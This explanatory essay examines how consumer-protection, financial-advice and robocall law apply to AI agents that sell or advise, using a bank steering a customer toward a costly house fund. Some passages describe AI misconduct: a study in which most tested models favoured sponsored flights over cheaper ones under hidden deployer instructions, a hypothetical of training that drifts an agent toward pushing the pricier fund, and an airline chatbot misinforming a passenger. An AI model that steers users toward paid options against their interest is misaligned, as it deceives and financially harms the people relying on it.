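# What sales and financial-advice regulation implies for AI agents that sell or advise

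## How the law separates selling from advising, and where AI agents fit

Sales law and financial-advice law both govern people who influence what others buy. Sales law covers anyone who promotes a product for gain, from a shop assistant to a telemarketer. Advice law covers people whom customers trust to tell them what to do with their money, such as investment advisers and, in part, stockbrokers. Legislators wrote most of both with humans in mind, but businesses now give the same work to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on a language model that can talk with people and take actions such as recommending, ordering or paying. It is commercially motivated when its operator earns more if the user makes one choice rather than another. The business that puts the agent in front of customers is its deployer, often a different company from the developer that trained the model.

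### Seller and adviser

A seller may favour its own interests. Nobody expects a car dealer to mention that a competitor has a better car, and courts tolerate a good deal of boasting, which American lawyers call puffery. *On Puffery* (Tushnet, 2019) quotes a federal appeals court that recognised two forms of it: boasts so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on them, and claims of superiority so vague that they amount to opinion. JD Supra's *Puff … Puff … Sue?* repeats the traditional formula that the buyer has no right to rely on such praise.

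Sellers may not deceive consumers. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, defines deception in a policy statement as a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, on a point likely to affect the purchase (FTC 1983). It considers the overall impression, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline. One company argued that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery, but it lost because the phrase appeared among other gross exaggerations and made them easier to believe.

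An adviser invites reliance, and for that reason owes more. The leading American case is about a newsletter with some 5,000 subscribers. On six occasions in 1960 its publisher bought shares, recommended them to readers as long-term investments, waited a few days for the price to rise, and sold. Two lower courts refused to make the publisher disclose this, since the regulator had proved neither an intent to harm readers nor any loss. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc* (1963), reversed them. In an ordinary damages suit between buyer and seller, it reasoned, fraud requires intent and injury. A fiduciary, someone who has taken charge of another's affairs, owes "utmost good faith" and must volunteer every material fact. The publisher protested that the advice had been honest. The Court thought this beside the point, because a private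 stake can bend advice "consciously or unconsciously" and the client is entitled to weigh it. (In *Lowe v. SEC*, in 1985, the Court took impersonal newsletters outside the statute, so the same publisher might escape it today. The account of what a personal adviser owes still stands.)

In practice, the main difference between the two roles is that an adviser must disclose what it earns on each product, while a seller usually doesn't have to. Neither the FTC's test nor the adviser's duty to disclose depends on intent, so a court applying either one to an AI agent wouldn't have to decide whether a language model can intend to mislead.

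### Why regulators step in

The FTC's statement gives a clue to when markets need help. The agency thinks hard before bringing a case over a product that is cheap, bought often and easy to judge, such as breakfast cereal, because a seller who wants repeat custom has little reason to lie. A pension meets none of these conditions. The customer knows less than the adviser at the start and may know little more twenty years later, because a poor return could come from bad advice or from a bad market. Sellers can also press for a decision before the customer has time to compare, and very often the other side of the deal pays the person doing the persuading.

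An AI agent could narrow the knowledge gap, since it can explain a fee at any hour, as many times as the customer likes. But it doesn't change who pays, which matters more when the agent is persuasive, as experiments have found some agents to be.

Lawmakers have come up with five kinds of control:

- Contact limits restrict when, how often and through which channel a seller may approach someone.
- Disclosure rules make sellers and advisers reveal who they are, who pays them and what the product costs.
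- Limits on conflicts ban or cap payments that reward advice which is worse for the customer.
- Duties about the recommendation require the adviser to have good reasons for thinking that it serves the customer.
- Cancellation rights let the buyer back out after the sale.

### A bank with two funds

Suppose a bank deploys an AI agent to advise a customer who has $100,000 to invest. The agent can recommend either of two funds. One is an index fund, which holds the shares that make up a market index and charges 0.2% a year. The bank runs the other fund and charges 1.2% a year. In the first year, the customer would pay about $200 in fees for the index fund or about $1,200 for the bank's fund.

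The difference compounds. If both funds earn 5% a year before fees, the money grows in twenty years to roughly $255,400 in the index fund and $210,800 in the bank's fund, a gap of about $44,600. In this example, the funds also carry similar risk, nothing in the customer's circumstances favours the more expensive one, and the bank earns nothing if the customer picks the index fund. Real cases are less clear-cut, but these simplifications isolate the conflict of interest, which is that the bank gains from advice that is worse for the customer.

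If the bank is only a seller, its agent may call the house fund superb but may not call it the cheapest. The agent doesn't have to mention the index fund unless leaving it out would make something else it has told the customer misleading.

Once the agent gives advice, the answer depends on which duty binds the bank. The mildest is the suitability duty, which requires the bank to have reasonable grounds to believe that a recommendation fits the customer's circumstances: income, savings, how soon they need the money, and how much loss they could bear. This duty rules out recommending a speculative fund to a retired widow. It limits the bank much less here, because both funds may fit the customer even if one is plainly worse.

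The best-interest duty is stricter. US brokers owe it to ordinary customers under *Regulation best interest*, whose current text is in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code. A broker who recommends a security must act in the customer's best interest when making the recommendation and may not put the firm's interest first. The bank's agent would therefore need a reason to choose the 1.2% fund based on the customer's interest, and on the assumptions above it has none. But the regulator declined to make brokers advise "without regard to" their own interests, according to *Regulation Best Interest*, a summary by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. A broker may have a stake in the recommendation as long as it does not come first. The rule also does not require the broker to monitor the account afterwards.

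A fiduciary duty is a duty of loyalty and care across the whole relationship. US investment advisers owe it under the 1940 statute that the Supreme Court interpreted in the newsletter case, and the SEC (2019), the securities regulator, reaffirmed it in a formal interpretation. American fiduciaries may still keep many conflicts of interest if they disclose them fully and get the client's informed consent. Disclosure would not justify recommending the 1.2% fund in this example, because the duty of care separately requires advice that serves the client.

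### Four positions an AI agent can hold

A merchant's own sales agent, such as Walmart's shopping assistant Sparky, is the easiest kind of AI agent to classify. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, report that Walmart's chief executive told investors in April that shoppers who used Sparky spent roughly 35% more than those who did not. Sparky may not have caused the extra spending, since people planning a large shop may be more likely to open an assistant. Either way, customers know the assistant belongs to the seller, so sales law applies to it fairly easily.

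The bank's agent in the example is an advice agent run by a regulated firm. The established products in this area are robo-advisers such as Betterment, a US investment adviser that builds portfolios from customers' answers to set questions. They are similar to the bank's agent but not quite the same, because their customers fill in a form instead of having a conversation.

General-purpose assistants that earn from advertising or referrals are the hardest case for the law, and ChatGPT is one of them. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI tells advertisers that ChatGPT helps people frame a decision, establish criteria and understand the alternatives, which is a fair description of what an adviser does. Sellers pay for the advertisements beside it. OpenAI states that it labels the advertisements, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and does not let them influence those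 answers. Owens and Law note that the company has also partnered with the financial-technology firm Plaid to offer personalised financial guidance based on users' income, debts and spending. Whether such guidance needs a licence depends on the regulatory perimeter, which separates activities that require a financial regulator's authorisation from those that do not.

The last type is the consumer's buying agent, which searches, chooses or pays on the consumer's behalf. In May 2026, Google announced such a product, the Universal Cart, along with updates to a protocol that lets AI agents complete purchases by themselves. Google also took in more than $260 billion from advertising in 2024, a figure cited in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). So although a buying agent nominally works for the consumer, its operator may also be paid by others.

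With one click, a user can move from something like an adviser to a seller without leaving the app. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Someone who clicks an advertisement in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, reports that OpenAI clearly marks these conversations as advertising and separates them from ChatGPT's own answers.

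Owens and Law would put AI agents under the fiduciary duties that human agents owe. To the objection that nobody understands these models well enough to guarantee their loyalty, they reply that this is a reason not to deploy the models, rather than a reason not to regulate them. That seems right for an agent advising on a pension, but too demanding for one planning a barbecue menu. A fiduciary duty on Sparky would oblige Walmart to send shoppers to a cheaper rival, which no human shop assistant has to do. The case for the duty is far stronger for assistants and buying agents, which invite people to rely on them. Owens and Law also write that AI agents operate with none of the rules that bind their human equivalents. This is an overstatement, which they partly concede later by listing existing consumer-protection and endorsement law among the tools enforcers already have.

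### How the money reaches the recommendation

AI services earn from recommendations in several ways. A merchant or bank earns the margin on its own products. An assistant can charge advertisers per advertisement shown or per click, or take a commission when the user buys. The more directly payment depends on a purchase, the more the operator gains from influencing the user's choice. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its annualised advertising revenue had reached $1 billion in under 200 days, and that advertisers in most campaigns now bid for clicks or outcomes. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company has told investors to expect $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030.

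There is a respectable case for letting this happen. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a monopoly platform that chooses how good a service to give each group of users, how much advertising to attach and what to charge. Advertising pays for useful service to people who would get none if the platform lived on subscriptions alone. Other users lose, including subscribers who see no advertisements, because the platform weakens its middle plans and can then charge more for the top one. In some settings a moderate cap on advertising leaves consumers better off than either a free-for-all or a ban. This is theory, and it treats advertising as a general drag on quality, so it cannot settle how much harm steering does. (Steering means moving a user towards an option because it pays the operator, not because it suits the user.)

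Revenue share gives a deployer a motive to influence what its agent tells customers, and the simplest way to do that is through the agent's instructions. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on recommending flights. The hidden instructions, which a deployer writes for its agent, suggested but did not require that the model favour certain airlines. Offered a sponsored flight and a similar one at nearly half the price, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Developers have since replaced these models, but the spread suggests that the same instruction can harm customers far more in some products than in others. Instructions do leave a written record, so an inspector who obtained the bank's would find the sentence instructing the agent to prefer house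 funds.

If the bank trained its model by rewarding conversations that ended in a purchase of the 1.2% fund, the model would drift towards whatever wording sold that fund, even if nobody had written down an intention to steer customers towards it. This is close to the unconscious bias that worried the Supreme Court in 1963, and an inspector could find it only by watching what the agent recommends.

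Ranking is the channel that advertising businesses know best. OpenAI uses a language model to read a user's intent across several turns of conversation and run auctions for the sponsored places, as Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes. Researchers have proposed auctions of several kinds, and the differences between them matter a good deal here. In some designs advertisers bid, word by word, to shape the answer while the model is writing it. Xu and colleagues keep the two apart. The model finishes its answer, and only then do advertisers compete to place ready-made advertisements in the gaps between passages. Advertisers bid on broad topics such as hotels or airlines, and the platform estimates how likely each gap is to concern each topic. The value of gap *j* to advertiser *i* is then approximately

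value(*i*, *j*) ≈ Σ over topics *g* of bid(*i*, *g*) × probability(*g* at *j*).

If a bank values an investment reader at $4 and cares about no other topic, a gap with a 70% chance of concerning investment is worth $2.80 to it. The bank can buy the gap for an advertisement but cannot pay to change the answer, and the platform can screen every advertisement in advance and label it.

The catalogue, the set of products the agent can choose from, is easy to overlook. Suppose the bank gives its agent honest instructions, an unbiased training objective and a fair ranking, but lists only its own fund. Every customer will hear about the 1.2% fund, even though the agent is trying to serve them well.

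Outsiders can also influence the options an agent sees. Many agents fetch information from other companies' tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101,363 openly reachable servers that use this standard in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on only 0.57%. That figure is a minimum, since it leaves out servers that require a login, and it counts servers rather than traffic. Only 9.3% of the advertisements returned carried an explicit sponsored label, and nearly two-thirds of the links hid their destination. On about half of the servers that returned advertisements, the server's operator had placed them, mostly as unlabelled links that earn a commission. Queries on the same subject also returned substantially different paid links when they showed an intention to buy. A bank's agent that looked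 up funds through such a tool could pass on a paid listing that neither the bank nor the customer knew about.

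## Deciding which rules apply to an AI agent and who answers for it

Suppose the customer with $100,000 asks both the bank's agent and a general-purpose chatbot which of the two funds to buy, and both recommend the bank's 1.2% fund. Following either recommendation would cost the customer about $44,600 over twenty years, but the customer may have a strong claim against the bank and hardly any against the chatbot's operator.

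A lawyer would reach that result by asking five questions. Is the agent recommending something, or only selling it? Does financial regulation cover the product? Is the recommendation personal? Does the company give such recommendations by way of business? And which company deployed the agent? The answers to the first three are much the same for the bank and the chatbot, but the answers to the fourth differ.

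### Selling or recommending

An agent that lists two funds with their fees is giving information, while one that calls its own firm's fund superb is selling. Before treating a message as a recommendation, American regulators also look for a "call to action", meaning a communication that would reasonably influence an investor to trade a particular security. The more closely the message is tailored to one person, the more likely they are to treat it as a recommendation.

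The National Association of Securities Dealers, then the brokers' self-regulatory body, applied this idea to websites in 2001. It did not count a search tool as making recommendations if customers could sort a broad range of funds by their own criteria and the tool didn't favour the firm's products. Software did make a recommendation if it analysed a customer's financial or online activity and then pushed particular investments. By that standard the bank's agent and the chatbot have both made a recommendation, since each used information about the customer's situation and named a fund.

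In the US, though, the best-interest duty binds only brokers and their staff, and a broker is a firm in the business of carrying out securities trades for others. An operator whose chatbot only talks is not a broker, but it would come much closer to being one if the chatbot placed the order and the operator earned a commission on it. Regulators regard payment per trade as a strong sign that a firm is a broker.

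### Whether the product is regulated

Both funds are securities, so American securities law applies whoever recommends them. Many other financial products are not securities. PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) gives the example of a consumer who wants a new credit card and asks an AI assistant to review their spending and compare annual fees. Even a highly personal answer is not advice about a security, so the federal adviser statute does not apply, and the consumer has to rely on banking law and general consumer law.

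British financial regulation covers more kinds of advice. Mills (2026) wrote *AI and the future of retail financial services* for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. The review points to separate rules on investments, mortgages and debt advice. People already use general-purpose chatbots in all three areas.

### Whether the recommendation is personal

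The 1940 statute defines an investment adviser as anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. The statute excludes most banks, which is one reason American banks usually sell funds through an affiliated broker or adviser. It also excludes publishers of genuine newspapers, magazines and financial publications "of general and regular circulation".

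In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court settled how far the exclusion for publishers goes. The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's money. Lowe kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop them. The Court ruled for Lowe because the newsletters gave every subscriber the same commentary without tailoring it to anyone's portfolio, and Congress had meant to regulate personal relationships between advisers and clients. The majority said that a publication must be genuine, offering disinterested commentary rather than a tout's promotion, and regular, with issues that are not timed to market events.

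A chatbot's operator could argue that it, too, publishes text for a vast audience. The argument looks weak for the fund question, because the answer goes only to one reader, who has just described their savings. If the bank had paid for the recommendation, the operator would also struggle to call it disinterested. A general explainer on index funds from the same chatbot would have a much better claim to the exclusion. Three justices would have decided the case for Lowe on free-speech grounds, and an operator told to register would surely raise that argument too.

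British law places a middle category between information and advice. The bank's agent could operate in any of the three:

- Guidance gives information or narrows down the options without a personal recommendation. The agent might explain how a 1.2% fee compounds.
- Targeted support lets an authorised firm make a suggestion designed for a group of customers with common characteristics. The agent might tell people with large cash savings and no early need for them that a certain kind of fund suits many in their position.
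- Regulated advice is a personal recommendation based on the individual's circumstances. The agent has given it once it tells this customer to put $100,000 into this fund.

These distinctions are easier to maintain in a scripted phone call than in an open conversation. A bank can train its call-centre staff to stop at guidance. But when a customer types "I'm 62 and retiring in three years, so which one?", an AI agent's reply could easily be regulated advice, so the bank has to design and test the agent to either decline or give advice that meets the full standard.

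General-purpose chatbots are under no such pressure to hold back, and their users supply personal details unprompted. In a survey for the Mills review, one in five people who already used AI for their finances had uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements. Regulated firms complained to Mills that they are not allowed to offer the personalised help that unregulated chatbots already give.

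### Whether the company does it by way of business

A company needs the FCA's authorisation only if it carries on a regulated activity "by way of business", which Mills explains as doing so continuously and for commercial purposes. The bank obviously meets this test. The chatbot's operator also runs a business, but it sells subscriptions and advertising, and answering questions about funds is a small part of what its product does.

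The FCA treats general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit and tools built specifically to give financial advice as probably inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Fatchett (2026), a solicitor writing for the advice trade, argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny, but accepts that there are legal complications.

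Fatchett has a point. British law defines investment advice more widely for unauthorised companies than for most authorised ones, so a narrow definition of advice cannot be what keeps the chatbot outside regulation. Since 2018, an authorised firm has generally had to make a personal recommendation to give regulated advice. An unauthorised company can give regulated advice just by advising on the merits of a particular investment, even in general terms. The chatbot's position therefore depends heavily on the business test, and in practice on the purpose for which its operator built and marketed it, so the same answer from the same model could require a licence under one brand name but not another.

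American law is, on paper, less generous to the operator. In 1987 the SEC's staff set out three signs that someone is in the business of advising, any one of which is enough:

- The person claims to be an adviser or to provide investment advice.
- The person charges an identifiable amount for advice, or earns a commission when the client acts on it.
- The person gives specific investment advice on more than rare and isolated occasions.

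A popular chatbot that names funds for its users seems to meet the last of these every day. But the staff wrote with financial planners and pension consultants in mind, and their view does not bind a court. The commission test is more useful for commercially motivated agents. An operator that earns money each time a user buys the recommended fund will find it much harder to argue that the advice is incidental.

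### Which company answers

Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI agent. Mills notes that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has confirmed that AI systems have no legal personality. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline tried to argue nearly the opposite about its website chatbot. A Canadian passenger had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told the passenger to buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

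Air Canada refused a passenger a refund and suggested that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024, British Columbia's small-claims tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages. The tribunal saw no reason for the passenger to trust one part of the website less than another. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, but the reasoning would be hard to reject in any legal system that holds companies to what they tell customers on their websites.

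The UK's consumer-law enforcer, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), takes the same position. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) says businesses are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

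The guidance also describes what a responsible deployer does. Before launch, it prompts the agent to respect customers' legal rights and avoid misleading them, including by omission, and it tests the results. After launch, someone with suitable experience regularly reviews the agent's conversations, and the business corrects faults quickly, especially when the agent talks to many people or to vulnerable ones. In one of the CMA's examples, a service that uses an AI agent to find the cheapest deals should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers. A bank that presented its agent as a comparison service while listing only its own fund would fall well short of that.

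A bank that deploys an AI agent is responsible for the agent's recommendations, whoever trained the model. The FCA likewise holds firms responsible for AI services that third parties supply. A named person at the bank is responsible too, because under the Senior Managers Regime UK financial firms assign each important area to an individual, who must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches there. With a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, the same company develops and deploys the model, and no such regime applies to its executives.

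Responsibility is harder to assign for OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, because two companies are involved in each conversation. If the bank sponsored one, the CMA's approach would make the bank answer for what the agent told customers, even though OpenAI supplied it. OpenAI may also be responsible, because consumer law can bind more than one business over the same sale. A sensible contract between the two would settle who keeps the records and who pays.

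### How the strain grows as people delegate more

So far the customer has asked a question and made the decision. Mills, then an FCA executive director, considered what happens to UK regulation as people hand over more of the task, and published the results on 6 July 2026. The review adapts a five-level scale from academic work on AI agents. Its labels describe the human's role, which takes some getting used to:

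1. As an operator, the person uses AI as a tool, for instance to summarise a product's terms.
2. As a collaborator, the person works with the AI, perhaps to compare savings products.
3. As a consultant, the person gives guidance while the AI takes the lead, for instance by drawing up a plan to switch accounts.
4. As an approver, the person signs off key steps, such as a transfer that the AI has prepared.
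5. As an observer, the person monitors an AI that acts within limits set in advance.

Mills then judged how well five parts of the UK framework would work at each level: the perimeter, the advice boundary, the Senior Managers Regime, the Consumer Duty (which requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers) and the operational-resilience rules (which require firms to keep important services running). In the table below, "harder" means what Mills calls increasing complexity.

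| Part of the framework | 1. Operator | 2. Collaborator | 3. Consultant | 4. Approver | 5. Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory perimeter | Works | Harder | Pressure emerging | Under pressure | May no longer fit |
| Advice and guidance boundary | Works | Works | Harder | Under pressure | Firms may exploit gaps |
| Consumer Duty | Works | Works | Works | Harder | Under pressure |
| Senior Managers Regime | Works | Works | Works | Harder | Under pressure |
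| Operational resilience | Harder | Harder | Harder | Under pressure | System-wide failure possible |

These judgements draw on 140 written submissions and many meetings. Nobody has measured them, but the pattern is plausible. Rules about how an authorised firm behaves keep working until the AI starts to act, because until then a human still makes each decision. Rules about who needs authorisation come under pressure earlier, when the AI starts to recommend. Mills writes elsewhere in the review that existing rules keep working through level 3. Given the table, that is too reassuring about the rules on who needs authorisation.

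The scale also leaves out commercial incentives, the most important factor for an agent with a motive to sell, because it measures only how much the customer delegates. A customer can lose heavily at level 3 by taking a bad recommendation and personally approving every step, while an honest agent at level 5 might do far less damage. Mills separately warns that referral fees, paid placement and the routing of customers to preferred firms could establish advice-like businesses outside the perimeter before regulators adapt.

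Consumers show limited interest in level 5. In April 2026, the polling company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK consumers with bank accounts for the review. It found that 36% would use AI that assists them with their finances, 30% would use AI that acts with their permission, and 20% would use AI that acts by itself within goals they had set. Nothing would persuade 24% to use AI in financial services. These are stated intentions about products that most respondents had never tried, so they are at best a rough guide to what people will do.

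More worryingly, only 40% of respondents correctly answered that they would have no formal route to recourse if something went wrong after they took financial advice from a general-purpose AI service. The rest either did not know or believed in protections that don't exist. The FCA found a similar mistake in a July survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments. EconoTimes reports that 44% of the younger respondents wrongly thought that regulation covered financial information from AI.

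### Whether existing law is enough

The UK's regulators have mostly defended their existing law, which is technology-neutral, meaning that it applies to what a business does rather than the tools it uses. In International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*, FCA chair Ashley Alder credits the principles-based approach with letting the regulator keep pace with AI. Mills agrees that the framework is sound overall, and firms that responded to the review wanted clarity about the current rules rather than different ones. The CMA's guidance and the Air Canada decision are the best evidence for this position, because both hold companies responsible for their AI agents without needing a new statute.

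The opposing worry is that influence over people's money is moving to companies that the financial rules do not cover. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Jonathan Herbst of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright asks how the framework should adapt if consumers increasingly rely on a few large technology companies' AI to make financial decisions. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has also warned that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral frameworks are still enough as AI improves, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*.

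Both positions can be right, because existing law is good at identifying who answers for an AI agent but much less clear about what a company outside the perimeter has to answer for. Air Canada's passenger won because the chatbot gave false information, but a recommendation to buy the 1.2% fund may contain no false statements. If an unregulated chatbot makes that recommendation, describes the fees accurately and conceals no payment, consumer law offers the customer little protection, since it contains no general duty to recommend the better fund. If the bank's agent makes the same recommendation as regulated advice, the customer can complain that it was unsuitable and take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

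Mills's first recommendation, which addresses this gap, is that the FCA consider reviewing the scale, nature and impact of general-purpose language models outside the perimeter. The review should finish within three to six months, so by 6 January 2027 at the latest. Lawyers on the review would examine how the "by way of business" test applies to general-purpose tools, when guidance becomes advice in a conversation, and how the rules on financial promotions and arranging deals apply. The FCA would then decide whether to amend its guidance, leave things as they are, or ask the government to move the perimeter, which only the Treasury can do.

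One intermediate option is the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a particular activity under FCA rules without requiring every company that does it to become fully authorised. That could suit an assistant that earns referral fees on investments, because the rules could cover its paid recommendations but not its help with recipes or homework. Mills also proposes that the FCA seek direct powers under that regime and under the consumer-protection statute that the CMA enforces.

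If the perimeter were widened so that every chatbot that discussed a pension needed a licence, some operators would probably make their products refuse the subject. Only about 9% of UK consumers use traditional regulated advice, so many of the people who lost this imperfect source of help would not get a better one. The Mills review raises the possibility of putting regulated firms on a more equal footing with chatbot operators by letting the firms use AI to give more individual support than the targeted-support rules now allow. The review is also cautious about the scale of the problem, because it had not observed technology companies trying to enter financial services as a core business. However, OpenAI's partnership with Plaid shows that a company can come quite close to financial services without making them its main business.

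The FCA responded on 19 October, when Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said in a speech that it was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work. One of the seven was to use AI to supervise firms. According to EconoTimes, Rusu asked the providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when their products generate financial information or advice, but set no deadline. The FCA also published examples of good practice for firms, which add no requirements. The same week, Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reported Rusu's view that the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice was becoming blurred.

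Three days after the speech, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, ruled out advocating a change in legislation, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Her position is in tension with a recommendation to consider whether the perimeter should move and to seek new powers. It also leaves disclaimers as the FCA's most visible measure for general-purpose chatbots. Customers who read a disclaimer would learn that they couldn't take a complaint about the chatbot's recommendation to an ombudsman, which could correct the mistake that Yonder found, but the disclaimer wouldn't change the recommendation itself.

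American regulators disagree about how much to do. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies excluded agentic AI from their guidance in 2026, while state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach. New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in the state, is gathering evidence first. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York's Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce* reports that in June the department's acting head, Kaitlin Asrow, signalled that it was working out how long-standing consumer protections should apply when AI agents buy things and arrange credit.

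The department then issued a formal request for information, shortly before 7 December, about consumer-facing agents from financial firms, AI developers and other financial-technology companies. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) lists the request's four subjects: uses, benefits and risks; data and training; agents' actions and the controls on them; and cybersecurity. The department already knows of financial institutions whose agents give personalised financial advice, and of consumers who use agents to compare prices, make purchases and cancel subscriptions. PYMNTS adds that the regulators want to know who pays for an assistant's recommendation of a credit card or bank account. The request creates no duties, but Asrow intends the responses to inform the department's future policy.

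Banks may meanwhile be trying to limit their own liability for AI agents. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents are unfair. The CMA's comparison of AI agents to employees suggests checking whether a bank could enforce any such term if a member of staff had made the same mistake.

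## Limiting how and when an AI agent may contact people

The bank could have its AI agent call 100,000 mobile numbers using a synthetic voice, rather than wait for customers to ask about its fund. American law restricts these calls regardless of what the agent recommends.

The main statute is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, adds detailed rules. The law is stricter with recorded sales calls than with live ones, and cost is a good reason for that. A salesperson must be paid and can hold only one conversation at a time, while a machine can play the same message to a whole city for very little money. An AI agent can answer questions and respond to objections as a salesperson does, but at a cost much closer to that of a recording. If its calls counted as live, a bank could use it to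 call almost anyone not on a do-not-call list.

### What the bank has to do

Most of the bank's obligations appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), an overview written for Congress. In the order in which the bank would meet them, they are:

1. Get consent. Outside emergencies, nobody may call a mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice without the person's prior express consent. For sales calls, FCC rules require that consent in writing.
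2. Check the National Do Not Call Registry, which dates from 2003. Advertising calls to a listed number are unlawful, even when a human makes them, unless the person has agreed in writing or already does business with the caller.
3. Call between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. in the recipient's time zone.
4. Say who is calling, and don't falsify the number on the recipient's screen in order to deceive.
5. Stop when the person withdraws consent.

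A human banker could call an existing account holder whose number is on the do-not-call registry. An AI agent would also need the customer's consent to use an artificial voice, because the account lifts only the registry's ban. The bank should also check whether the number has changed hands since its owner agreed to calls. The FCC provides a database for this, and if it shows no change, the caller is protected from liability for reaching a stranger by mistake.

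Phone calls can also be traced. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, phone companies digitally sign calls to vouch that the caller has the right to use the number displayed. About 45% of traffic carries the full signature. The signature helps investigators follow an unlawful call back from one phone company to the next, but it covers only the call's routing, so it can't show that an AI agent will be speaking. Proposals from the FCC (2025) would have phone companies verify who is calling.

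### Whether a synthetic voice is "artificial"

In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to suggest they skip the primary. In February the FCC ruled that AI-generated human voices are "artificial" under the TCPA, so callers who use them need consent. The phone company that transmitted the New Hampshire calls later paid a $1 million penalty.

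That summer the FCC proposed more specific rules in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). Callers would have to mention AI when they ask for consent, and again at the start of each AI-generated call. In *APA Comments*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and allied consumer groups supported both disclosures for some calls but thought them unnecessary for many others. The proposal seems to have stalled. A bill now before Congress would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a person, a requirement that would be less pressing if the FCC had already adopted its rules.

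The 2024 ruling also carries less weight in court than it did when the FCC issued it. Many trial judges used to treat the agency's readings of the TCPA as binding. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges must interpret the statute themselves, and that they must respect the agency's view but need not follow it.

Companies have already used this freedom to defeat two FCC positions. In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that a pest-control company did not need written consent to make prerecorded sales calls to one of its customers. The TCPA requires "prior express consent" but does not say that it must be in writing, and the court refused to add the FCC's requirement that it be written, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fifth Circuit Holds TCPA Does Not Require Prior Express Written Consent*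 (2026). The decision binds courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Maatman, Riley and Garippo (2026), in *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA*, expect it to encourage challenges to other FCC rules. The decision creates a particular problem for AI agents, because a customer in Texas who tells the bank's agent "sure, ring me about that" may have agreed to automated sales calls without much thought.

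People can sue over breaches of the do-not-call rules if they receive more than one "telephone call" in twelve months. In July another appeals court ruled, in a case about advertisements for home sleep tests, that text messages don't count as such calls. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) points out that the ruling is binding only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, covers only that kind of suit, and doesn't affect stricter state laws.

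The ruling on AI voices should hold up better in court than either of those positions. Even a judge who ignored it would have to apply Congress's word "artificial", and it is hard to think of an ordinary meaning of that word that excludes a computer-generated voice.

### Taking consent back

In 2024 the FCC adopted the "revoke-all" rule, under which a person who had agreed to automated messages from a company could stop all of them by replying "stop" to one kind. Banks and utilities warned that a customer who stopped payment reminders could also lose fraud alerts. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, also wanted the FCC to reconsider the rule. The agency postponed it twice. Its *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026) extended the delay to 31 January 2027.

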